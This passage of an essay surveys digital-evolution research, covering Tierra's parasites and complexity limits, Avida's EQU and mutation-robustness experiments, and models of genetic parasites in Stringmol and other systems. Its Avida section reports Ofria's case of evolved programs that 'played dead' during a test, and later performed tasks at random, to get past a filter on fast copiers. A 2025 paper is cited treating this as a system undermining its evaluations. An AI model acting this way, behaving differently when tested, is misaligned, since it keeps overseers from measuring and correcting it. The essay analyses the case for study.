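Ray's settings influenced which programs evolved, most clearly through the slicer. Equal time slices create what *Evolving Parallel Computation* calls "a strong selective pressure for size reduction". This setting therefore favoured the fall from 80 instructions to 22, even though Ray did not write the shorter programs. When he made the slicer favour long programs, genomes grew, usually into the upper hundreds of instructions and in one run past 23,000. When he made it neutral to size, genomes stayed near 80 instructions for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within a couple of million steps. The reaper also favoured programs that ran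 without errors.

Parasitism also depended on Ray's design. If he had prevented programs from running one another's code, 45aaa could never have reproduced. His templates made a neighbour's copy procedure easy to find, and he had written that procedure into the ancestor as a separate block that any processor could enter and leave. Ray acknowledged that the operating system and instruction set determine which relationships between programs are possible.

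Tierra made parasites possible, but no rule gave extra time or memory to a program that used its neighbours' code. The benefit of doing so depended on which programs were nearby. The parasite 45aaa spread quickly among ancestors but declined once they became scarce, and it died out among copies of 79aab. Its code was the same in every case and Ray changed no rule, so the differences in its fitness came from the rest of the population. To this extent, Ray's claim is right. Although his settings largely determined whether programs became shorter or longer, he did not plan the sequence from parasites to cheaters, which resulted from open competition. Results from one simulated computer cannot show whether parasites must appear wherever programs can replicate.

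### The end of novelty

Ray had hoped for much more than parasites. In his 1991 paper, he aimed for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago. He thought programs that evolved freely might continue to become more varied and complex. He wrote that worms and viruses on real computers, unlike Tierra's programs, were unlikely to evolve.

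Ray was later less hopeful, writing in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich adaptation Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* notes that most of a run's diversity appears in its earliest stage. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) reports that with more favourable time slices, genomes lengthened in bursts, but the pauses between bursts kept getting longer. Researchers attributed this to an environment that offered too little to adapt to.

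Some populations went extinct. In two of Ray's long runs, the most common programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the mutation rate per instruction stayed the same. At Ray's usual rates, a genome of 1,000 instructions would pick up an average of 0.4 to 1 copying errors each time it reproduced, so accurate copies became too rare to sustain the population.

Mark Bedau, an artificial-life researcher, proposed a way to measure whether evolution continues to produce useful novelty. His statistics add up each variant's abundance over time, so a variant that soon vanishes counts for little, and then subtract what would be expected by chance. To estimate this, researchers run a "shadow" version of the system in which no variant has an advantage. *Diversity Evolution* explains how the results distinguish systems with no adaptation, systems that are well adapted but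 produce nothing new, and systems that continue to produce successful variants. The last group is divided further by whether diversity has a limit. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Bedau applied the statistics to Tierra and other systems, and that none reached the class with unlimited diversity.

The number of successful variants might level off while individual programs still became more complex. Russell Standish of the University of New South Wales checked this directly. Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, counted two programs as equivalent if they behaved alike in contests against all the other programs in his sample. He then estimated a program's complexity by changing its instructions one at a time:

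C = ℓ − Σ log₃₂ nᵢ

Here ℓ is the program's length, and nᵢ is how many of the 32 possible instructions can occupy position i without changing the program's behaviour, including the one already there. If only the existing instruction works, nᵢ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the position adds a full unit of complexity. If all 32 work, the logarithm is 1 and the position adds nothing, so junk code makes a program longer without making it more complex.

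Standish studied a length-neutral run of 6 billion steps. Genomes grew from 80 instructions to 526, but complexity did not increase. With a fuller version of the measure, which also tried pairs of changes, the ancestor scored about 70 and none of the later programs in his sample scored higher. One of them, 397 instructions long, scored only 34. The measure depends on what counts as the same behaviour, and this was a single run that Standish did not consider especially long. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating growth in length as growth in complexity.

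In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish next looked for a better setting of the slicer, trying values of s from 0.9 to 1 in runs of up to 10 billion steps. With s at 1, genomes lengthened until one program filled more than half the memory, which left no room for an offspring and ended the run. Values around 0.95 or 0.96 worked best, and one program at those settings reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity. But that program appeared within the first 50 million steps, and only simple programs arose after about 4.1 billion.

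Standish also suspected that Tierra's random numbers limited the system's total complexity. Like most programs, Tierra generates them with an algorithm, and an algorithm cannot create information that was not there at the start. He replaced them with numbers drawn partly from unpredictable physical events inside the computer. Complexity seemed to rise slightly, but he thought the difference was probably not statistically significant.

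Ray responded by giving evolution a larger and more varied world. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he conceded that Tierra's programs had become only modestly more complex. He could not tell whether digital evolution had had too little time and space or whether computers were a poorer medium than organic chemistry. On Earth, much of the increase in complexity had followed the appearance of organisms with many specialised cells, so Ray looked for a digital equivalent in programs whose threads could do different jobs.

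In an earlier experiment, which Ray described in 1994, the ancestor used two threads, each of which copied half the genome. Its descendants evolved to use as many as sixteen, the most the system allowed, and divided the work evenly among them. Every thread still ran the same code, so in Ray's terms the programs had more cells but not different kinds of cell.

Network Tierra, his next system, ran on a network of real computers when no one was using them. The available processor time differed between machines and changed as people came and went. The first program had ten threads, which Ray called cells. Two copied the genome, and the other eight each gathered data about a different machine, then compared their data and recommended where to send the offspring. Unlike programs in the original Tierra, these used information about their surroundings to choose where their offspring went, but Ray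 had written that ability into the first program.

Ray counted two threads as the same type of cell if they ran the same instructions, so the first program had two types. He hoped that evolution would produce more, and it produced a third when the work of the eight sensory cells split into at least two tasks carried out by separate groups. Ray took this as a first sign that Network Tierra could produce the kind of change he wanted. Standish judged the project a mixed success, because programs with many cells had persisted under mutation but complexity had not continued to grow. Ray wrote that no evidence yet showed whether digital evolution could approach what evolution had done on Earth or would fall many orders of magnitude short.

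## Avida: digital organisms that stopped copying when tested

Ray's programs in Tierra had nothing to do except copy themselves. The physicist Chris Adami and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology kept self-copying in their own system, Avida, but also rewarded programs for carrying out calculations. Researchers at Michigan State University later used Avida. One of them, the computer scientist Charles Ofria, reported that some of his programs copied themselves quickly in their normal environment but not in the test he had built to detect fast copiers.

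### Separate memories and rewarded tasks

*Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) presented a system inspired by Tierra. Tierra's programs shared one long memory and could affect others some distance away, which made it impractical to divide a large run among many processors. Avida instead places each program in its own grid cell, where it interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Adami and Brown linked this local interaction to a rise in diversity.

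Each program also has its own protected memory, so in Avida's usual form it can run only its own code and can't use a neighbour's copy procedure as Tierra's parasites did. Parasites can appear only if researchers give one program a way into another, as they have in separate host-parasite experiments. Avida also has no reaper. When a program divides, its offspring typically replaces the program in a neighbouring cell, so programs compete for space as well as processor time.

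Avida supplies numbers to the programs. If a program reads some of them and outputs the correct answer to a rewarded calculation, Avida runs its instructions faster. Discover (2005) described an early example from the late 1990s, when Adami tried to evolve programs that could add. He gave a small reward for reading a number and producing an identical output, a larger one for reading two numbers at once, and the largest for adding them. Within six months his programs were adding reliably, some of them by methods that he found baffling.

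Avida therefore mixes imposed fitness with open competition. Nobody picks the parents of the next generation, and a program that calculates well but fails to copy itself leaves no descendants. The extra time helps a program only through the additional copies it makes before a neighbour's offspring replaces it.

### The evolution of EQU

The best-known Avida experiment rewarded organisms for performing nine tasks. Ofria ran it with Adami, the philosopher Robert Pennock and the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who had been following the evolution of bacteria in his laboratory since 1988. Darwin had recognised that organs such as the eye, which need many parts working together, were a difficulty for his theory, and he answered that they must have evolved through simpler forms that were already useful. Fossils rarely preserve every step, but Avida can record every mutation. *The evolutionary origin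 of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used these records to trace the whole ancestry of a complicated piece of code.

The code they were interested in performs an operation called EQU, short for "equals". EQU compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so for 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001. Avida's instruction set had only one logical operator, nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and gives 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five uses of it:

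1. 1100 nand 1010 gives 0111.
2. 1100 nand 0111 gives 1011.
3. 1010 nand 0111 gives 1101.
4. 1011 nand 1101 gives 0110.
5. 0110 nand 0110 gives 1001.

A program also has to read both inputs, keep the intermediate results in the right registers and output the answer. Avida's strings are 32 bits long, and a program gets no reward if even one bit of its answer is wrong. The shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

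Each task multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands the task requires. The two simplest tasks therefore doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program could collect each reward only once in its life, but rewards for different tasks multiplied together. Lenski and colleagues calculated fitness as

fitness = (ℓ/E) × M

Here ℓ is the program's length, E is the number of instructions it must run to produce an offspring, and M is the product of its rewards. Length is included because Avida gave longer programs proportionally more time, as Tierra's slicer did when Ray made it neutral to size. A program could raise its fitness by running fewer instructions to copy itself, which reduces E, or by performing more tasks, which increases M.

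Each population began with 3,600 identical programs, enough to fill the grid. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. It could not perform any of the nine tasks, and no single mutation would have let it perform even the simplest. Copying introduced an average of 0.225 mutations into each offspring of the ancestor. Each run lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's copying speed.

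Of the 50 populations that evolved under these conditions, 23 acquired EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none acquired it. The second group produced more genomes, about 21 million per population compared with 12 million, because its programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of length 50, so the extra genomes made almost no difference without selection to preserve partial progress.

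No particular simpler task was necessary for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the reward from one or two of the eight simpler tasks, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every arrangement and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every task earned a reward. The difference could plausibly be due to chance. In the 23 original populations that evolved EQU, the parent of the first program to perform it could already perform between four and eight of the simpler tasks.

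The researchers examined one successful population in detail. Its line of descent reached EQU at the 111th step, counting only offspring that differed genetically from their parents. A single mutation produced EQU at that step, but the resulting program relied on many instructions that had evolved earlier. Disabling any one of 35 of its 60 instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler tasks.

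### Harmful mutations as steps

Of the first 111 steps towards EQU in this population, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations lowered fitness by less than 3% and may have persisted because a beneficial mutation soon followed in the same genome, but two cut fitness by more than half.

One of these came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. It disabled NAND, one of the simplest tasks, and only two programs ever had the resulting genome. To test whether EQU depended on this harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first program to perform EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation, though harmful by itself, was essential in combination with the next one.

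They repeated this check across the 23 successful populations. In five, the mutation immediately before EQU had been harmful, and in three of those five, reversing it eliminated EQU. These lineages crossed the kind of gap that had stopped some of Ray's populations in Tierra. A program with a harmful mutation can still leave a few offspring, and in these cases one of them happened to acquire the mutation that made up for the harm.

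Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler tasks from which EQU could be built. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it explains complex features as modifications of simpler ones that were already useful. The reply is fair, and the 50 populations that failed to evolve EQU without those intermediate rewards support it. But the experiment is weaker evidence about what programs will evolve when nobody rewards particular tasks, because the researchers chose EQU and set its value. They left the code and the order in which the simpler tasks appeared to evolution. The code differed from one population to the next and used between 17 and 43 instructions for EQU.

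The supply of rewards mattered as well as their size. In the 2003 experiment, any number of programs could earn the same reward without reducing its value. Ofria later limited the supply of numbers for each task, so the reward for a task shrank as more programs performed it. Discover reported that an intermediate supply allowed three or four specialised types to coexist, whereas earlier experiments had usually ended with one dominant type. Ofria told a journalist that when he repeated the EQU experiment with limited supplies, every population evolved EQU, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected that having several types provided more starting points. The journalist did not give the number of runs.

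### Survival of the flattest

In the EQU experiment, a program's fitness depended on its own speed. But a fast program may produce many defective offspring, which matters more at higher mutation rates. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested whether a slower program could outcompete a faster one because its genome tolerated mutations better.

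They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors under identical conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genome from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. They then made the two genomes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the winner switched from the faster genome to the slower one as the rate rose.

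An invented example shows why. Suppose that harmful mutations are always fatal, that U is the average number of mutations per copy, and that h is the fraction of possible mutations that do harm. If mutations occur independently, the share of copies that escape harm is e⁻ʰᵁ, so a program with copying rate r leaves working copies at the rate

r × e⁻ʰᵁ

Suppose the fast program has r = 1.5 and h = 0.8, and the slow one has r = 1 and h = 0.4. With an average of half a mutation per copy, the fast program produces working copies at a rate of about 1.0 and the slow one at about 0.82. With two mutations per copy, the rates are about 0.30 and 0.45. The slow program does better once the average exceeds about one mutation per copy.

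Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape in which neighbouring points are genomes that differ by one mutation. The fast program is on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations lower fitness, while the slow one is on a lower but flatter hill. This picture explains the phrase "survival of the flattest" in the paper's full title. Survival of the flattest is still natural selection, because only lasting copies count towards fitness and many of the fast program's copies fail at a high mutation rate.

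Wilke and colleagues chose the 12 pairs because they differed greatly in speed, so any win by the slower genome would be striking. The 12 consistent results are good evidence that robustness can outweigh speed, but they do not show how often the two conflict, because the other 28 pairs differed less in speed. Later researchers looked for a related effect in very small populations, where harmful mutations can spread by chance alone. *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* compared genomes from 100 populations of 100 programs with genomes from 100 populations of 10,000, to see which kept their fitness better when the population shrank to 50.

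### Ofria's test

Speed and robustness are difficult to study separately because selection acts on both at once. While studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, Ofria tried to hold speed constant to observe robustness alone. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes his account of the attempt.

Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. Avida eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. This should have prevented copying rates from rising.

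Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that his test always supplied the same input numbers, while those in the normal environment varied. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's numbers. They appeared not to reproduce at all, so Avida let them through. Back in the population, they performed the rewarded tasks, gained processor time and copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

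Ofria then made the test draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to improve. Programs now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed the test, it could still perform the task later and copy faster.

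His third attempt succeeded. He had Avida track copying rates along each line of descent and, while the population was running, eliminate any program that would have out-reproduced its ancestors.

### How the test selected for passing

Ofria's filter eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster in the test than its parent did. Among the remaining mutants, those that copied fastest in the normal environment left the most copies. If a program's rates in the test and the normal environment were always equal, no mutant faster than its parent could survive. But the constant inputs allowed the two rates to differ, so any mutation that raised the normal rate without raising the test rate would pass the filter and spread.

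Such a mutation can be simple, because Avida's programs already read numbers and perform operations on them, and their next instruction can depend on the result. Suppose the first number in the test is smaller than the second. A mutant that skips a rewarded task whenever the first number is smaller will pass the test every time. In the normal environment, where the order varies, it will still perform the task about half the time. It would leave more copies than a program that never performs the task, and a later mutation that responded to the test's numbers more precisely would do better still. This sequence is hypothetical, because neither published account gives the code that Ofria found, but it shows how the response could improve in small steps.

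A program can "recognise" a test in the sense that its behaviour depends on a number that occurs in the test. It needs no information about why the number matters, who Ofria is, how the filter works or what happens to fast mutants. The behaviour comes from the population's history, in which mutants that copied quickly after reading the number were eliminated and the survivors descended from programs that did not.

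Random performance is even simpler, since it does not require the program to distinguish the test from anything else. A program could achieve it by performing a task only when the varying inputs satisfy some condition. To see why this pays, suppose that a task doubles copying speed and that a program performs it with probability q during its life. Its average speed is then 1 + q times that of a program that never performs it. Suppose also that a fraction u of its offspring carry a mutation that changes nothing important but sends them to the test, where those that perform the task are lost. Compared with a program that never performs the task, this one leaves

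(1 + q)(1 − uq)

times as many surviving copies. With q = 0.5 and u = 0.2, the result is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, an advantage of 35%. A mutant that performed the task every time would be faster, but it would never get past its first test. The mutant that performs it half the time fails on half of its first attempts too, but in a large population other mutants like it will keep appearing, and only one has to get through for its descendants to spread.

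Repeated tests would have made this harder, because a program that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. Ofria eventually solved the problem by instead having Avida track copying rates along lineages in the running population. This measured the advantage that mattered to the programs' spread, so T and N could no longer diverge in the same way.

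Descriptions of the case compare the programs to animals that play dead. Lehman and colleagues write that the programs were in effect "playing dead" in front of what amounted to a predator. Ofria told Discover that the programs had tricked him, and imagined them saying "Let's play dead". The analogy describes the outcome well, since the behaviour kept programs in existence by making them look harmless when tested, but it implies a motive that isn't needed to explain the process.

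### The evidence for the case

The story rests on Ofria's recollection. The first published version, in Discover in 2005, dated the events only as "not long ago", and a fuller version followed in 2018. Neither specifies how many populations behaved this way, how large the speed increase was or how often the programs stopped copying when they read the test's numbers.

The two accounts also differ on what the programs did. In the 2005 account they stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, while in the 2018 account they stopped copying altogether. Either response would get a program through the test. A program that processes no numbers earns no rewards, so it copies at its basic speed, which need not be faster than its parent's. Stopping completely goes further than was needed to pass. The 2005 account also omits the second round, in which programs performed tasks at random.

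Lehman and colleagues collected the 2018 account along with many others. They asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for surprising results, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Those who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so Ofria's version is first-hand, and the paper describes the collection as fact-checked. But the collection cannot show how common surprising results are, because it was not meant to include experiments in which the programs did what the researcher expected.

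Later writers have made the case sound more like a formal study's finding. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) includes it among historical examples of systems that undermined their evaluations, and credits the organisms to Wilke and colleagues. It adds that a system may be able to deceive in this way without being strategic, which fits Ofria's account. But what happened in the tests is known from Ofria's recollections, not from published results.

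Better-documented experiments support parts of the explanation. The closest parallel in the collection comes from Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, who were evolving neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. They presented food and poison in strict alternation without realising that this mattered. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last time. These networks scored well without learning anything about food, because the order of presentation predicted the answer. Randomising the order solved the problem, but randomisation did not solve Ofria's, probably because the networks faced a series of objects and could not guess correctly every time, whereas a mutant in Avida needed to be slow only once.

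Another experiment in the collection shows that evolved programs can carry information about their surroundings. Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised them for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. But one evolved a step counter that tracked the distance travelled, and the organism stopped exactly at the end.

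Selection can also produce misleading signals. Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that could switch on a blue light and were rewarded for finding food and avoiding poison. In some populations, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue beside the poison. *From Cues to Signals* (2013) used Avida to study a similar question: under what conditions prey evolve to influence predators through mimicry. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) began with prey that moved at random and could evolve better ways of sensing and avoiding predators. In both Avida studies, the researchers supplied instructions for sensing the surroundings. By contrast, Ofria had supplied numbers only as inputs for logic tasks, and they became a cue because his test happened to use the same ones every time.

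Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) also studied inactivity deliberately, using digital organisms to test whether intermittent resources select for sleep, even though sleeping organisms are vulnerable to active competitors. Their study concerned saving effort when resources are scarce, and it used no filter to detect fast copiers. None of these experiments repeats Ofria's test, but they make his account credible by showing that evolved programs and robots can exploit accidental regularities, keep useful information and mislead others. A direct replication would need to record how often programs copied themselves inside and outside the test, then change the test inputs to see whether the difference disappeared.

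## Whether parasites are inevitable among replicators

Parasites appeared the first night Tierra ran, but ordinary Avida populations, which have protected memory, have none. Either parasites arise wherever there are replicators and Avida is an exception, or they arise only where a designer lets replicators use one another's copying machinery. Biology seems to support the first explanation, since nearly all cellular organisms carry viruses or other genetic parasites. The few that don't are mostly bacteria that live in or on other organisms and have lost much of their genome. In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) argued that a population of replicators without parasites cannot last, whatever the replicators are made of.

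### The argument from instability

Their thought experiment concerns a replicator that carries instructions for a replicase, the machinery that copies it. The replicase has to recognise what to copy, so the replicator also carries a recognition signal, which in known organisms is much shorter than the genes. A copying error might delete part of the replicase instructions but leave the signal intact. The shortened sequence can no longer make a replicase, but other replicators' replicases will still copy it, and faster than before because there is less to copy. Further deletions speed up copying even more. Viroids, small RNAs that cause disease in plants, are close to the limit of this process, since they encode no proteins and rely entirely on their host's machinery.

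A replicator could protect itself completely from parasites only if its whole genome served as the recognition signal, so that any deletion also stopped copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that this state is unstable. Recognising the whole genome takes more resources than recognising a small part of it, with no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants that check less of the genome therefore spread, and parasites can exploit them.

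Their appendix applies the same reasoning to defence in general. Let R be the number of replicators and P the number of parasites. With slightly simplified symbols, the model is

dR/dt = R²S/(1 + αe) − dR

dP/dt = qPRS/(1 + e) − dP

On the right, d is the rate at which both types decay. S is the fraction of resources still free, q is how many times faster the parasite copies, e is the strength of the defence, and α sets how much of the defence's effect falls on the replicators themselves. R is squared because a replicator must meet another one to be copied.

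Now let a few parasites enter a population of replicators at equilibrium. They die out only if

(1 + e)/(1 + αe) > q

If a parasite copies twice as fast as the replicators and the defence has α = 0.1, e must exceed 1.25 to stop the parasite, which slows the replicators' own copying by 11%. If α is 0.5 or more, no defence can stop this parasite, because the left side of the inequality never exceeds 1/α, which is then at most 2.

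A strong defence that places little burden on the replicators can therefore work. But the burden remains after the parasites are gone, so Koonin and colleagues expect undefended variants to take over and parasites to return. The equations do not include this last step, since they keep e fixed. Some evidence for it comes from microbes, which lose defence genes significantly more often than other kinds of gene.

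### Objections to the argument

In a referee's report published with the paper, the biologist Eric van Nimwegen agreed that populations without parasites are hard to stabilise but denied that the argument came close to a proof. He pointed out that working recognition signals might be so different from one another that no mutation could turn one into another, so a fully protected replicator could not loosen its check gradually. He also suggested that well-defended replicators might coexist with poorly defended mutants. Parasites would survive on the mutants, so the defence would remain useful. Koonin and colleagues replied that real recognition signals are simple and change easily, and that they saw no evidence for the more complicated arrangement.

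Van Nimwegen objected most strongly to the physics. Koonin and colleagues had derived the burden of defence from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. He answered that replicators live by using up energy, so thermodynamics does not require evolution to minimise its use. Koonin and colleagues kept the physics but replaced "thermodynamic" with "evolutionary" in the title. The argument does not depend on who was right. Even a defence that imposed no burden would decay while parasites were absent, because selection would not remove the mutations that damaged it.

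A more serious limitation is that parasites can arise without lasting. In a well-mixed population, where any replicator can meet any other, the model's parasites outgrow the replicators and both collapse. Berezovskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, found that the simplest host-parasite model is unstable but that a slight modification lets the two coexist.

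### Parasites in Stringmol

Stringmol, an artificial chemistry, comes close to the replicator in the thought experiment. Its molecules are strings of symbols that also work as programs. When two strings meet, they may bind where their sequences match, and the pair runs as a single program. The hand-written ancestor, 65 symbols long, copies whatever string it binds to, which at first is another ancestor. A parasite is a string that another string copies but that cannot copy it back. Stringmol does not score its strings, and they decay at random, so a sequence lasts only if other strings keep copying it.

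In early experiments the strings were well mixed, and fast-copying parasites soon drove the populations extinct. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells. A string could bind only to another string in the eight surrounding cells, and a new copy needed an empty cell nearby. Each of their 20 runs started with 100 ancestors. Parasites arose almost at once, and 12 populations died out. The other eight were still alive after two million steps.

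The grid helped because parasites could harm only the replicators near them. Replicators spread into empty cells in waves, and parasites grew along the back of each wave while the front kept moving. A population was safe only once these waves had formed, and many died out before then.

The surviving replicators evolved defences, which Hickinbotham and colleagues traced in detail in one run. An early defence was to copy more slowly. The replicator first overwrote itself with its own code, which changed nothing, and only then copied its partner. This delay reduced the advantage parasites got from being short. For example, if copying took one step per symbol, a parasite of 20 symbols would be copied three times as fast as a replicator of 60. With a delay of 60 steps added to every copy, the times would be 80 and 120 steps, so the parasite would be copied only 1.5 times as fast.

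Later replicators handed control to their partner partway through and copied it only if its code handed control back. Short parasites lacked that code, but new ones soon had it because they came from damaged replicators rather than from older parasites. The replicators then evolved two more checks. A parasite that could pass all the checks was hardly shorter than a replicator, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions (about 6%) were still parasitic.

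When parasites became scarce, simpler replicators without the elaborate checks spread, and parasites returned. Koonin and colleagues predicted this cycle, although the detailed evidence for it comes from a single run. Stringmol is less helpful for judging whether parasites need an opening from the designer, because it provides one. Its ancestor copies any string that binds to it in the right place, whereas programs in Tierra and Avida copy themselves. The experiment does show how quickly parasites can arise once replicators copy others in this way.

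Space also matters in other models of RNA-like replicators. Takeuchi, Hogeweg and Koonin (2011), in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes*, note that parasites can destroy a well-mixed population and that spatial structure can prevent this. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008), in *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, held that complex replicators need some kind of spatial isolation, and that parasites can then help complexity evolve. In a model by Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, when copying took longer, parasites evolved so that replicators copied them less readily.

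Compartments can suppress parasites more effectively than a grid. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (2020) describes a model of primitive cells whose genes contribute to a shared metabolism. The researchers turned a quarter of all gene copies into parasites that contributed nothing and replicated 50% faster. When a cell divides, some offspring receive fewer parasites by chance, and those offspring grow better. After about 16 generations, the parasites had almost disappeared. This result contradicts the claim that parasites must persist, but it doesn't test whether they must arise, because the researchers introduced them.

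### Host-parasite experiments in Avida

In Avida, too, researchers introduced the parasites. Fortuna and colleagues describe a parasite in Avida as a self-copying program that runs inside a host and takes processor time from it. Researchers choose the rule for infection, and under other rules the visiting program can be a mutualist instead.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) used this arrangement to test how parasites affect their hosts. A host obtained the resources it needed by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions earned no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions, and it then received 80% of the host's processor time. The ancestral host and parasite could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. The researchers ran 50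 populations with parasites and 50 without, all well mixed.

EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the populations without them. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, EQU had evolved only when simpler tasks earned rewards. Here the parasites had the same effect as those rewards, because they made it dangerous for hosts to perform the functions they already had.

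This led to harder functions because the parasites kept their old functions as they gained new ones. Otherwise, hosts might have switched back and forth between two easy functions, with the parasites following. Parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed one. A host lineage that returned to an abandoned function would meet parasites that could still use it, so it could escape only through a function new to the population, and the remaining ones were usually harder. A hard function gives no general protection, since a parasite that performs it can infect the host just as easily.

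To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through some runs. In others they held the mix of parasite types constant, or replayed the changes recorded in an earlier run, so that the parasites no longer responded to the hosts. In all three cases the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them. They also picked one resistant host, then one parasite that could infect it, and so on for 50 rounds. This removed the variety of parasites that kept old functions dangerous, and the hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

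Parasites also changed which mutations were possible. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in those that had evolved without them. Selection could produce this difference without foresight, because lineages whose offspring switched functions easily were more likely to survive an infection.

These results are strong evidence about what parasites do to hosts, but weak evidence about whether parasites must arise. The researchers added 400 parasites to each population near the start and wrote the rule that let them infect hosts. In 12 of the 50 runs the parasites later died out, nearly always after the hosts had evolved one of the harder functions, and no new parasites replaced them. In Stringmol, damaged replicators would have supplied new parasites.

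### Stealing energy

A program can also exploit another without using its copying code, by taking the energy that copying requires. Jha, Cicala and colleagues studied this possibility in *Tapes Together Strong* (2026). They used 16,384 programs that each began as 32 random bytes, and self-copying programs arose among them. Each round, the simulator joins the programs in pairs, and both members of a pair can read and overwrite all of their joint memory. A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner. Each instruction uses one unit of energy, and each program receives 24 units per round and can save up to 255. The program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction.

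Jha and colleagues added an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from a program's partner but gives the program only 80% of it. Whatever its partner does, a program gains by stealing, but two programs that steal from each other waste energy that both need. The researchers call programs that do not steal while copying "cooperative", even though these programs still reproduce by erasing their partners.

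Stealing remained rare when programs received equal energy, even when the simulator paired them at random. Jha and colleagues explain that a program that steals too much exhausts the pair's energy before it has finished copying itself. If E is the energy each program receives, L the number of writes a copy requires, s the amount stolen with each write and g the fraction that arrives, this happens when

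2E < L(1 + (1 − g)s)

With E = 24, g = 0.8 and an efficient copier of 11 bytes, the limit is about 17 units. In a test without mutation, programs that stole 32 units at a time did much worse than programs that stole 16, as expected. But a wider set of runs, with several values of g, fits the limit less well. Stealing programs averaged 7.5% of the population when s was 24 and 30% when it was 64, although larger thefts should have exhausted more pairs.

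A simplified game suggests that timing matters as well as waste. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One player's strategy then replaces the other's, and the player with more energy is more likely to win. Defectors took over when the simulation compared the players' energy after the exchange, because their gain immediately helped them win. With the same payoffs, cooperators took over when the comparison used the players' energy from before the exchange.

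Jha and colleagues then let players inherit the timing rule along with the strategy. Cooperators won when mutual defection reduced players' energy or left it unchanged, and they kept a substantial share of the population even when mutual defection increased it. Defection also spread in one version of the machine-code experiment, in which the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units.

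Spatial structure again mattered when some parts of the grid supplied more energy than others. Randomly paired programs remained simple and short of energy. When programs interacted only with their neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the energy-rich areas and later spread into the poor ones.

### What lets exploitation in

In each of these systems, one replicator can use something another needs for copying. In Tierra this was a neighbour's copy procedure, in Stringmol the copying of any string that binds, and in the later experiments processor time or energy. Programs in ordinary Avida share none of these, so parasites of these kinds cannot arise there. The claim that parasites are inevitable is therefore too broad for replicators in general, but it is well supported for those that share copying machinery and select what to copy by matching only part of its sequence. Under those conditions,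 ordinary copying errors produce parasites without anyone designing them.

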